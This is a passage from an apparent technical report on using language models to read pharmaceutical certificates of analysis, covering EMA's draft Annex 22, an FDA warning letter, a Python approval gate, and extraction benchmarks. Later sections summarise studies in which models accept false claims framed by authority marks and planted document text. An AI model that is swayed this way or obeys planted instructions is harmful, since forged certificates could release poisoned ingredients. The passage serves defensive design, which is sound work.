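Another clause, which would be a problem for any kind of model, requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau believes that most organisations have never measured their human error rate. For a document gate, the company would need to know how many false certificates its own staff approve.

The consultation ran until 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. One of the main objections was to the prohibition itself. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports a conference talk in which Brendan Cuddy of EMA said many respondents did not want the guidance to ban particular technologies. They preferred risk-based rules that took account of how critical the task was, what the manufacturer used the model for, and what controls and oversight were in place.

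A good argument for that view is that a model poses less risk when it copies a colour into a database than when it approves an ingredient. But the draft already allows language models in non-critical work, so the dispute is about whether additional controls could make a language model safe enough for critical decisions.

EMA held a workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The first day was open, and on the second the drafting group met in private to review what the experts had said. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, for the opening comments from industry and the first topic. EMA also invited academics and regulators. It wanted to know how reliably guardrails (controls placed around a model) can prevent or catch invented data. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which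 no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a trade notice about the workshop, described EMA as reassessing its position. EMA said, more cautiously, that it was still considering the implications of the consultation. Drapeau thinks regulators would be unlikely to hold such a workshop unless they were willing to reconsider, but he presents this as his own reading.

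The prohibition has no legal force yet. EMA said in February 2026 that it expected a final document by the end of the year, and its inspectors' working group planned to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter. On 4 November 2026, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A company that builds a gate now for medicines sold in Europe should check the current text before assuming that the prohibition will or won't apply.

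### An American warning about AI

FDA has no equivalent prohibition. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance that, according to Drapeau, sets out seven steps for a company to assess whether a model is credible for a defined use. But in April 2026 it took action against a drug maker over the company's use of AI.

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, told FDA inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA found that the firm had not properly reviewed these documents. Inspectors also pointed out that it had never validated its manufacturing process before selling the products. The firm replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it.

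FDA told the company that if it resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that earlier warning letters about AI dealt with whether the AI system was itself a medical device. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the head of FDA's drug centre later repeated the demand for human review, but FDA has not explained how much review is enough.

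Purolea's AI agents wrote documents, and nothing in the letter suggests that they read certificates. The case still matters because a gate compares certificates with a specification, and an agent could write that specification incorrectly. If an agent wrote a limit of 1.0% for diethylene glycol instead of 0.10%, and nobody checked, a gate could read every certificate correctly and still approve poisonous glycerin.

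### Writing the approval rule as ordinary code

The safest place for the approval rule is a short program outside the model. The model fills in fields from the page, and the program decides what happens to the drum. Here is a simplified version in Python:

```python
def passes(result, claim):
    return (result is not None
            and result["unit"] == claim["unit"]
            and claim["low"] <= result["value"] <= claim["high"])

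def decide(cert, spec, records):
    if not spec:
        return "hold"      # no approved specification
    if cert.get("warnings") != []:
        return "hold"      # the model flagged a fault
    for field in ("manufacturer", "lot", "expiry"):
        if not cert.get(field):
            return "hold"  # required field missing
        if cert[field] != records["confirmed"].get(field):
            return "hold"  # no match with the outside check
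    if cert["expiry"] <= records["today"]:
        return "hold"      # out of date
    for name, claim in spec.items():
        if not passes(cert.get(name), claim):
            return "hold"  # printed result missing or out of limits
        if claim["own_test"]:
            if not passes(records["own_tests"].get(name), claim):
                return "hold"  # no passing test of this drum
        elif not records["supplier_validated"]:
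            return "hold"  # supplier's results not validated
    return "approve"
```

Only `cert` comes from the model. The buyer's staff write and approve `spec`, which contains the limits and marks the claims that need the buyer's own test. The buyer's other systems supply `records`, which shows the results of outside checks, the laboratory's results for this drum, and whether the supplier's validation is up to date. The model must not be able to change `spec` or `records`.

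The program can approve a drum only on its last line. It holds the drum if a field is missing, a unit is unfamiliar or a result is over the limit, and if the program crashes, the drum stays where it is. Every claim has to pass, which avoids the problem with weighted scores. Only a person can reject a drum, after finding out whether the drum is bad or the model misread the page. In an American drug factory, the program would send "approve" to the quality unit as a proposal.

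The model has no field for its opinion of the certificate. A program can't check a sentence such as "this certificate meets all requirements" against anything, and text in the file might have influenced it. The model can still give warnings, because a false warning only takes up some of the buyer's time, while a false assurance could release the drum. If it finds that somebody signed the certificate before the test date, for example, it can pick that fault from a fixed list, and the drum goes on hold.

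A low confidence score can also be a reason to hold a drum, but a high one should never help to approve it. The European draft suggests that a model could mark a result as "undecided" when its confidence is very low. Drapeau objects that a language model can be wrong and still assign a high probability to its words.

The program's first check, for an approved specification, also stops people from using the gate on materials it was not set up for. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, describes an AI tool that had learned to classify manufacturing problems at a sterile factory. When a packaging site used it, the tool rated every problem medium or low, although some should have been high. Each rating looked reasonable to the person who approved it. The company now requires a formal assessment before a new site can use the tool. Similarly, a gate set up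 for glycerin should hold a drum of ethanol until someone decides what an ethanol certificate may settle.

This sketch does not apply the pharmacopoeia's rounding rule, so it would hold some drums that should pass. It also handles only numbers, so a claim such as "colour: conforms" would need a list of acceptable answers. The program always makes the same decision from the same fields, but the model may not extract the same fields each time, so the gate as a whole would still not meet the European draft's requirement for identical outputs.

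### The glycerin drum, claim by claim

For a drug maker in the United States, the claims on the glycerin certificate might divide up like this:

| Claim | Why it matters | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, including the limits for diethylene and ethylene glycol | An error can kill, and substitution is profitable | Its own test of every drum |
| Manufacturer | Traders may remove or replace the name | Confirmation from the manufacturer |
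| Lot number | The certificate may belong to other goods | A match with the drum's label and the manufacturer's records |
| Expiry date | A seller with old stock gains by changing it | Confirmation from the manufacturer |
| Purity | A seller can save money by diluting the glycerin | The certificate, if the buyer has validated the supplier's results; otherwise its own test |
| Water content | Too much water weakens the syrup, but later tests may reveal it | The same as for purity |
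| Colour | An error does little harm, and staff can see it when they open the drum | The same as for purity |

The American rule requires validation even for the claim about colour, because it makes no exception for harmless properties. A company outside the drug industry could accept that claim from any supplier. It is harder to decide whether a certificate is enough to establish purity. A buyer might reasonably test every lot from a supplier that is new or whose price is suspiciously low.

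The two drums described earlier have identical certificates, but only the first is genuine. The model extracts a diethylene glycol figure of 0.02% from both certificates. The manufacturer confirms the lot, and the supplier's validation is up to date. The program still holds both drums, because neither has a laboratory result of its own. The buyer's chemist then samples them and finds 0.02% in the first and 8% in the second. The program approves the first and keeps the second on hold.

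If the fraudster had lied only about the water content, the program would have approved the second drum too. The buyer accepted that risk when it relied on the supplier's figure for water, and it might not discover the lie until it next tested the supplier's results.

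## Extracting the values from an honest document

Once a buyer has validated a supplier, the approval program relies on the certificate for values such as purity and water content. If the program misreads one of these values, it can release a bad drum even if everyone involved was honest.

Suppose a supplier tests two lots of glycerin, A and B, and reports the results truthfully on one certificate. The laboratory writes decimals with a comma. The buyer has received a drum from lot B.

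| Test | Limit | Lot A | Lot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | at least 99,0% | 99,6% | 98,5% |
| Water | at most 0,5% | 0,3% | 0,9% |
| Chloride | at most 10 mg/kg | 4 mg/kg | 0,002% |
| Ash | at most 0,01% | < 0,01% | < 0,1% |
| Sulfate | at most 20 mg/kg | 8 mg/kg | |
| Appearance | clear, no particles | conforms | conforms* |

*\* Repeat test. The first sample contained particles.*

Lot B is unrealistically bad, so that each reading error has a fault to hide. Purity and water are outside their limits. So is chloride, because 0.002% is 20 mg/kg. For ash, the residue left after burning a sample, the laboratory can only say that the figure is below 0.1%, which could still be almost ten times the limit. The sulfate result is missing, and the first appearance test failed. Any one of these is a reason to hold the drum, but a single reading error can remove it:

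| Reading error | What the model extracts | What happens to that line |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal comma read as a thousands separator | Purity 985% | Passes if the specification has only a minimum |
| Limit column read as the result | Water 0.5% | Passes |
| Value taken from the neighbouring lot | Water 0.3% | Passes |
| Wrong unit | Chloride 0.002 mg/kg | Passes |
| "Less than 0.1" stored as zero | Ash 0% | Passes |
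| "Less than 0.1" stored as 0.1 | Ash 0.1% | Fails, as it should |
| Missing result filled with a plausible value | Sulfate 8 mg/kg | Passes |
| Footnote left out | Appearance: conforms | Passes |

Reading the limit as the result is particularly dangerous because a limit always meets itself, so the line would pass however bad the real result was. Dropping a "less than" sign is harmless for ash but not for a test with a minimum, where "less than 99.0%" would become 99.0% and meet a minimum of 99.0%. The model can also misread commas the other way, taking a thousands separator for a decimal point. If an English laboratory reports 1,200 mg/kg and the model extracts 1.2 mg/kg, the result will pass almost any maximum.

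### How accurately models extract values

Safety data sheets resemble certificates in that they contain chemical names, numbers and units, often in tables. Lee, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Large language model-based screening of substances and their composition*, tested two models on the sheets for 59 air fresheners and cleaning products, in English and Korean. The models had to extract each substance's registry number and its minimum and maximum concentration, and an entry counted as correct only if all three matched a list that two researchers had compiled by hand. Over 301 entries, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 1.00 and ChatGPT-4o had 0.94. (F1 combines the share of extracted entries that are correct with the share of real entries that the model found, and 1.00 is perfect.)

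ChatGPT-4o's mistakes included some from the table above. In three cases it misread a concentration range, once giving "more than 10 to 100" for a substance listed at 1 to 10%. In four cases it gave a wrong registry number, and in seven it omitted the number. It also extracted nothing for 14 entries in five sheets that were scanned images.

Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, got much worse results from ten safety data sheets. They asked for 235 fields, including long first-aid instructions, and tried 21 combinations of model, prompt and input format. The best combination, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, was 84% accurate. The models were told to return a null value for missing information, but they filled in 11% to 28% of the fields that should have been empty.

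The models in that study were old by 2026, and the task was harder than extracting three items per substance, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But Lee and colleagues excluded the 20 entries with no concentration, along with two whole products. Their near-perfect score therefore doesn't show what a model would do with lot B's empty sulfate cell.

Work on scientific papers suggests that numerical results are harder to extract than descriptions. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, which used 36 studies from systematic reviews, ChatGPT-4o extracted 81.6% of background details without error but only 64.4% of outcome data. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (Simsa, Buts and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, on 43 psychology papers. Accuracy ranged from 79.6% to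 91.3%, and was generally higher when the models could copy information directly than when they had to infer it.

In a table, the model must also match each number to the right row and column. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) identifies this as one of the points where models begin to fail. *TeleTables* (2026) tested 20 open-weight models on 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in telecoms standards. When given the table, general-purpose models answered 85–92% correctly, and accuracy fell as the tables became more complex. Suppliers also lay out their tables differently. *Large language model driven transferable key information extraction mechanism for nonstandardized tables* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names varied layouts as an obstacle, along with existing methods' need for many annotated examples.

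*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 14 systems and 370 business documents. More than half the systems scored above 90% on documents of up to ten pages, which is longer than most certificates. The best system, which scored 96.6%, was a product of the researchers' own company, so the ranking needs some caution. The order changed considerably on scanned pages, where Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.4% and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 74.2%. A buyer who receives certificates by fax should therefore test models on faxed documents before choosing one.

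### From fields to certificates

An accuracy of 99% per field sounds safe. But if a certificate has 20 fields and errors are independent, the chance that every field is correct is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 certificates in 100 would therefore contain at least one reading error. To reduce that to two in 100, the model would need to read 99.9% of fields correctly.

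Measured results show a similar gap. In Goh and Mueller (2026), *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, GPT-5 extracted personal information in 56 categories, such as age and street. It got 97.9% of the fields right, but only 46% of the documents were error-free. If the errors were independent, about 30% would have been error-free, so the mistakes seem to cluster in difficult documents. A real gate with 99% accuracy per field might therefore have errors on fewer than 18 certificates in 100, though some would have several errors.

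Most of these errors would not cause a false approval. If every result on the certificate is within its limit, misreading one may cause a false hold or make no difference. An error can cause a false approval only if it falls on a result that should have stopped the drum. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 certificates report one failing result, and that the model misreads 1% of fields at random. It would then misread a failing result about once in 5,000 certificates, and some of the misread values would still be outside the limit.

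This figure assumes that errors occur at random, but they may depend on a supplier's layout. If one layout leads the model to mistake the limit column for the results, the model may do so on every certificate from that supplier. All of that supplier's failing lots would then pass, while the gate's average accuracy across hundreds of suppliers would hardly change. A buyer should therefore measure accuracy separately for each supplier's layout, especially on certificates with failing results.

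### A schema that allows "not stated"

An extraction schema is a fixed list of the fields that the model must return, with the type of value allowed in each. For one result on lot B's certificate, the model might return this record:

```json
{
  "test": "ash",
  "lot": "B",
  "status": "stated",
  "printed": "< 0,1",
  "unit": "%",
  "page": 1,
  "box": [690, 412, 742, 430],
  "notes": []
}
```

The `status` field can also be "not stated" or "unreadable", so the model can return something other than a number for the sulfate result. Simsa and colleagues told their models to answer "check" when unsure, because they found that models tend to invent an answer if they aren't allowed to abstain. The option helps but isn't enough, since the models given safety data sheets were allowed to return null and still filled empty fields.

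The model copies each value exactly as printed, and ordinary code converts it. This keeps the "less than" sign in a result such as "<0.1". The code can compare 0.1 with a maximum, because the true result must be lower, but it should hold the drum if the limit is a minimum. The code can also work out what a comma means from the rest of the certificate. For example, the comma in a purity of "99,6%" can only be a decimal separator. If a certificate gives "1,200" and nothing else on it shows whether the comma is a decimal or thousands separator, the code should hold the drum.

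A schema prevents output that the approval program can't use, such as a result without a unit, but it doesn't make the contents correct. A model that has to return a number in a "result" field may well return the limit instead. In a different benchmark also called *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), 90% of the outputs for one group of documents were valid, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 models and found that prompts which helped weaker models produce valid structures also increased errors in the content.

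The schema can also cause errors. *AI-assisted literature mining of perovskite ink formulations* reports that only 36% of the concentrations a model extracted were correct, though the sample was small. The model sometimes confused an additive's concentration with the main ingredient's. Part of the error also came from the model returning only one concentration per ink when the reference data stored several. A certificate schema with room for only one water result would create the same problem when the page covers two lots, which is why the record above has a `lot` field.

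### A pointer to the place on the page

The `page` and `box` fields are a source pointer, giving the page and rectangle where the model found the value. A reviewer can use the pointer to go straight to the right cell, and code can check it automatically. If the rectangle for lot B's water result is in the "Limit" or "Lot A" column, the code puts the drum on hold. If the rectangle for sulfate is empty, the model has probably invented the value.

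Current systems are not good at pointing to where a value appears on the page. Zhang and colleagues counted a pointer as correct only if the value was right and its rectangle sufficiently overlapped the right words. The best system had an F1 score of 46.4%. It scored 84.9% when it only had to give the right page, but that doesn't help on a one-page certificate. The general-purpose models and coding agents in the comparison returned no pointers by default, so a buyer using one would need a separate component to find each value on the page.

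A simpler method is to ask the model for the exact words that support a value and have code search the document for them. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) did this with scientific papers and could not find about 6–8% of the quotations. Excluding text that explained tables and figures lowered the share to 0.6–1.4%. The 6–8% range is more relevant to certificates, which consist mostly of tables. Some of the missing quotations may have been real text that the software rearranged when it converted the file.

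That check accepted quotations that were 70–80% similar to the source, which is too loose for test results. "Water 0,3%" and "Water 0,9%" differ in one character out of ten, so they are 90% similar. For a certificate, the numbers, signs and units must match exactly.

Even a value that exactly matches text in the document can come from the wrong place. A search for "0,01" on the glycerin certificate finds both the ash limit and lot A's result. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) divides a match's score by the number of equally good matches, so a value found in two places gets half the score. A gate could also require the row and column headings to match. But merged headings can cause a model to put a value in the wrong column, and they may cause the same error in this check.

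A correct pointer doesn't show whether the model converted the value correctly. The model can point to "0,002%" but return the unit as mg/kg, and the code will miss the error unless it compares the unit too. A pointer also can't reveal a footnote that the model ignored, because the model returned nothing for it. *VERDICT* (2026) therefore estimates the probability that the value is correct separately from the probability that the location is correct. A gate should require both probabilities to be high.

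### Unit and range checks

Code can catch values that make no physical sense, such as a purity of 985%. In an example from Goh and Mueller, a model extracts 31 February as an invoice date, which any date library would reject. The same code can convert between percent and mg/kg, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

Other checks depend on what the buyer knows about the test. If the laboratory's method can't measure chloride below 1 mg/kg, a result of 0.002 mg/kg must be wrong. If every earlier lot had between 2 and 8 mg/kg, the result is at least suspicious. The code could also hold any drum whose result is identical to the limit. This would catch most cases in which the model reads the wrong column, but it would also hold drums from any lot that really is exactly at the limit.

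Range checks miss wrong values that look normal. For example, if lot A's water content of 0.3% is recorded for lot B, the check won't catch the error because 0.3% is plausible for lot B too. In *OCR-Based Field Extraction for Archaeological Pottery Metadata* (2026), misread digits in scanned records produced plausible but wrong values, which made one field especially prone to error. Tightening the range doesn't solve this, because the most dangerous misreadings fall within the same limits as good results.

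### Two extractions compared

If two models separately extract the values from the same certificate, code can hold the drum whenever they disagree. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, reports about 80% accuracy for a single model extracting data from studies. When GPT-4-turbo and Claude-3-Opus both extracted the data and agreed, accuracy was 94%. Invented answers fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%.

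The pottery study combined two models for reading the scans with two ways of extracting the fields. Overall accuracy was above 87%, and when all four combinations agreed, the value was correct in 98.7% of cases.

But the remaining 1.3% matters, because agreement makes a wrong value look well supported. The extractions were far from independent. The two scan-reading models shared 60% of the errors when used with a rule-based extractor and 71% when used with a language model. Suppose two extractors each misread 2% of fields. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same field 0.04% of the time. If they shared 60% of their errors, both would misread it 1.2% of the time, which is thirty times as often.

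Two models are more likely to make the same error if both receive the same faulty text from the ingestion layer. For example, if OCR turns "0,9" into "0,3", both models will extract "0,3". To avoid this, one model should read the page image while the other reads the extracted text. It also helps to use models from different companies. When Zhang and colleagues built the answer key for their benchmark, they compared systems from different families because related systems share mistakes. Running one model twice is the weakest check because it may make the same mistake both times.

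In the study by Lee and colleagues, comparing the two models' answers would have revealed nearly all of ChatGPT-4o's mistakes, because Gemini's results were almost perfect. Users can't count on a second model being that accurate, particularly on documents that are hard for every model.

Some systems use the second model as an auditor instead. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026), one model extracts data from a chemistry paper, and a different model checks the finished record against the paper. An auditor can look for omissions and explain suspected errors, but seeing the first model's answer may lead it to simply accept that answer. For the few values that determine whether a drum is released, a separate extraction is a stronger test than an audit.

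### Holding low-confidence values

Holding a drum when the model's confidence in a value is below a threshold works only if wrong values tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. How far that is true depends on the model.

Gurram asked models to state their confidence in each field they extracted from shop receipts, and used AUROC to measure how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct field had a higher confidence value than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.845, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.684 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.610. Haiku used only 13 different confidence values, so a threshold for accepting its answers could be set only coarsely.

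Goh and Mueller also tested confidence measures. One used the probabilities that a model assigned to the words it generated. Its usefulness varied widely between models, and some companies don't make these probabilities available. Asking a model to judge whether an answer was correct worked moderately well. Goh and Mueller's own method, which combines the results of five such requests, did better, but their employer, Cleanlab, sells trust scores for extracted data.

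To set a threshold, a buyer needs documents with known answers. Gurram combined the model's stated confidence with other signals, such as whether repeated extractions agreed and whether the value appeared in the source. He then chose thresholds intended to keep errors to 10% of accepted fields. With Sonnet, the system accepted 32% of fields, of which 9.6% were wrong on average, but the error rate was above 10% in nearly half of the random splits of the data. Lowering the target to 5% reduced the share of accepted fields to about 12%.

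Receipts were a hard test, since Sonnet worked from OCR text without seeing the image and got only 49% of fields right before filtering. On an easier set of forms, the system accepted 49% of fields at the 10% target. The automatic scoring was also too strict. Three people rechecked 149 of the accepted receipt fields and found only two errors, or 1.3%. But if each field on a 20-field certificate had a 1.3% chance of being wrong, about 23% of certificates would contain an error.

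The buyer should use one set of documents to train the combined confidence score, another to choose the threshold and a third to test the result. When Gurram used the same documents for training and for choosing the threshold, the error rate was 12.7% instead of the intended 10%. Each certificate must be entirely in one set, because fields from the same page tend to be right or wrong together. When Gurram tried to guarantee the error rate without assuming that fields on the same receipt were independent, the system could accept only 6% of fields on average, and it accepted none in 19 of 40 splits. His paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and the results come mainly from one set of receipts, so these figures may not carry over to certificates.

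Abstention can catch blurred digits and cells that are ambiguous to the model. It misses wrong values that the model returns with high confidence, such as a limit from a clearly printed column. Simsa and colleagues found that most of their models could convey uncertainty in contentious cases, but a clearly printed 0.5% is not a contentious case.

### Results and footnotes that the model leaves out

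The controls described so far mostly check values the model has returned, so they work less well on omissions. In the tests by Grill and colleagues, the models missed between 14% and 25% of the fields that were present. Zhang and colleagues found that systems reading long documents tended to drop whole records instead of misreading them.

The approval program already holds a drum if a test in the buyer's specification has no result, but it can miss a failed test that the specification doesn't mention. Suppose the supplier also tested lot B for odour and reported "fails: smells of solvent". If the buyer set no limit for odour and the model extracts only the tests in the specification, the program never receives that result and can approve the drum.

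The schema should therefore ask for every test on the page, including those the buyer didn't request, and have any footnotes recorded in the `notes` field. Code can then hold the drum if it finds a failed test or an unexplained note. As a second check, the code can take the text of the page, remove everything the source pointers cover, along with known addresses and disclaimers, and search what is left. An asterisk, the word "repeat" or a number with a unit would be a reason to hold the drum.

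On lot B's certificate, this check would find the footnote about particles even if both models had left it out. It would cause false holds when a supplier changes its disclaimer, and it works only if the ingestion layer captured the text. If a scan cuts off the bottom of the page, the code can't find the footnote, and only the asterisk beside "conforms" shows that something is missing.

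## Why a model passes on a false claim

A model that extracts every value correctly from a forged certificate passes on the forger's numbers.

### Copying and judging

A company may want the model that extracts values from a certificate to judge the certificate too, but the two tasks require it to treat the page in opposite ways. When extracting, the model should return the printed value even if it looks wrong. If a certificate reports 8% diethylene glycol and the model returns 0.08%, a more usual figure for glycerin, the gate would not receive the one result that should have stopped the drum. When judging, the model should compare the printed value with all other available information, including what it learned in training, and object if they don't fit.

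Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) measured how much these jobs interfere with each other in *Task Matters*. They identified the answers that each of six models gave consistently, then showed the model passages that supported or contradicted those answers. Some contradictions were plausible and others were absurd, such as the claim that a dance party caused the grooves on a moon of Mars.

When the models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, they were hardly affected by passages that contradicted their training. They did worse when they had to answer from the passage in their own words. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with supporting ones, even though it was told to ignore its own knowledge. It also couldn't reliably follow the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from training. It then scored 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8%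 with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. The plausible passages came from real sources and weren't necessarily false, so the drop shows that the model had trouble ignoring a passage but doesn't measure how often it accepted false claims.

These results help explain why earlier research seemed to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models favoured what they learned in training, while Xie and colleagues (2023) found that convincing text often changed their answers. The task makes a large difference, and plain copying is the safest task for a certificate.

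Suppose one prompt asks the model both to extract the results and to decide whether the certificate is valid. The prompt doesn't specify what the model should do when the page conflicts with its training, so the model may change a value it should have copied or accept one it should have questioned. "Valid" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the results are within their limits, that the certificate hasn't expired, or that the named laboratory issued it.

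In the closest test to this, Sun and colleagues gave models two contradictory passages and required them to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible. The researchers also found that models relied more on a passage when it was repeated. A reply that copies out every result before giving a verdict repeats the certificate's claims, which might make the verdict more favourable, but the researchers did not test this layout.

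Making two separate requests to the model is safer. In the first, the model copies the fields. In the second, it checks for a fixed list of faults, and the approval program can use any faults it finds only to hold a drum.

A model that grades another model's extraction can also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o graded an answer to whether you can treat toothache at home. The answer matched the reference answer, "yes", but also repeated the passage's advice to polish the tooth with sandpaper. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its only task was to compare the two answers. A grader could similarly mark a faithful copy of an alarming test result as a reading error.

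### False advice in hospital notes

In February 2026 *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues of how often models accept false medical claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes its three sets of texts. For the first, two physicians added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The second set consisted of 140 health myths that physicians had chosen from more than 760 posts on two public forums. The third was a set of invented clinical cases, 300 in all according to the press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*

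Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai, the health system where several of the researchers work, reports nine models and more than a million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate, study shows* (2026) reports 20 models and more than a million prompts. The journal's own comment, which appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The journal is the best authority, but none of the three explains the difference.

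The models were asked to judge the claims, and Science-Based Medicine quotes a basic prompt that asked whether a recommendation contained any medically incorrect information. The models still accepted about 32% of the false claims. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that they accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of the social-media myths. Acceptance was also low for the invented cases.

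Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the hospital notes and forum posts contained different claims. A popular myth may appear in a model's training data next to its rebuttal, whereas physicians had made up the advice in the notes. The invented cases also complicate the explanation, because the models rejected most of the false claims in them even though physicians had designed the cases to be realistic.

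The researchers then repeated the claims with ten kinds of bad argument around them. Most of these made the models more likely to reject the claim. When the prompt added that many people supported it, acceptance fell to about one in eight. Only two kinds of argument raised acceptance overall. A senior doctor's endorsement raised it to 35%, and a warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences raised it to 34%. Both increases are small, and the endorsement may not explain all of the first, because the example that Science-Based Medicine quotes also changes the question from whether the advice contains an error to whether it is correct.

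Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, while the small model Gemma-3-4b-it accepted about 64%. But gpt-oss-20B, a medium-sized model, had the lowest practical rate of all. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones. One of them, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt, and a gate that did the same would also hold every good drum.

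A buyer shouldn't use the 46.1% as an estimate of a gate's miss rate, because most false certificates should be harder to judge than the hospital notes. A doctor can recognise cold milk as a bad treatment for bleeding without meeting the patient, so the models had a fair chance of finding the error. But no knowledge of chemistry can show that a particular drum contains 8% diethylene glycol when its certificate gives 0.02%. As with the hospital notes, models may let false claims through in other formal, professional documents even when the prompt asks them to look for errors.

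### Marks of authority

Other experiments kept the false claim the same and changed only who supported it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note overturned 45–88% of answers that had been correct. The five open-weight models changed the fewest answers when the note was hedged and the most when it was presented as verified, so the presence of a note alone doesn't explain the effect.

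In most of the models, a user who claimed expertise had less influence than the verified source. A company therefore can't assume that a model that resists false claims from users will also resist them in an official-looking document. Kumar and Chopra add that a model could ignore a command planted in a document and still accept the document's false statements.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily stop a model from passing on a false claim. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, got 54.3% of a set of medical questions right. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when someone with the lowest level of stated expertise endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when the endorser had the highest level.

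*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested how different marks of authority affect small open models. Qwen2.5-7B followed false claims, such as that grass is purple, 90% of the time when the text presented them as definite and 14% of the time when it called them an unverified rumour. References to evidence, a credible source or a consensus also had an effect, but whether a speaker was certain or admitted that they might be wrong made almost no difference.

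A certificate may carry several such marks, including a letterhead, an accreditation number, a named test method and a signature. None of these experiments used certificates, so they don't show how much a letterhead would influence a gate. But a forger can easily add all of these marks. A cautious design would give the judging model only the dates, tests, values and units, and leave out the letterhead and any statement that somebody had verified the results.

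The order of documents may matter too. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on a misleading passage together with a correct one. All six gave the misleading answer more often when the misleading passage came first, but this order also put it closer to the question, which might explain the result. If a company puts a certificate and the manufacturer's reply to an enquiry in one prompt, the certificate could still influence the answer even if the reply contradicts it. Ordinary code can compare the lot numbers and dates in the two documents without this problem.

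### What the page alone can reveal

Suppose a drum of glycerin contains too much diethylene glycol, and the seller could send any of four false certificates with it:

| Version | What is on the certificate | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic contradiction | Diethylene glycol: 0.14%, 0.15% and 0.16%; mean 0.05% | The mean should be 0.15%, which is over the limit |
| Impossible date | Lot made on 15 March, test completed on 12 March | The lot did not exist when the laboratory tested it |
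| Implausible value | Density 1.12 g/ml | Glycerin has a density of about 1.26 g/ml; diethylene glycol's is about 1.12 |
| Consistent forgery | Diethylene glycol 0.02%, dates in order, density 1.26 g/ml | Nothing on the page |

Code can catch the first two by recalculating the mean, allowing for rounding, and checking that the dates are in a possible order. The third requires some chemistry, though code can catch it too if the buyer has set a range for density. If not, a language model may notice the problem from what it learned in training, and this is probably the most useful thing a judging model can do.

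None of these faults proves fraud. A clerk may have mistyped a date, or the software may have read 04/03 as 4 March when an American laboratory meant 3 April. Some apparent contradictions aren't mistakes. A purity of 99.8% and a water content of 0.5% add up to more than 100%, but they can both be correct because laboratories often calculate purity as if the sample contained no water. The gate should hold the drum until someone has explained the discrepancy.

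Models can find impossible numbers, but they don't always use what they find. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models statistics that could not be right. In one case, an analyst had studied 2,400 customers and reported a margin of error more than 50 times too narrow. When the models had only this claim to review, each identified the fault at least 95% of the time. But when finding a fault required specialist knowledge of a statistical test, no model identified it in more than 23% of reviews.

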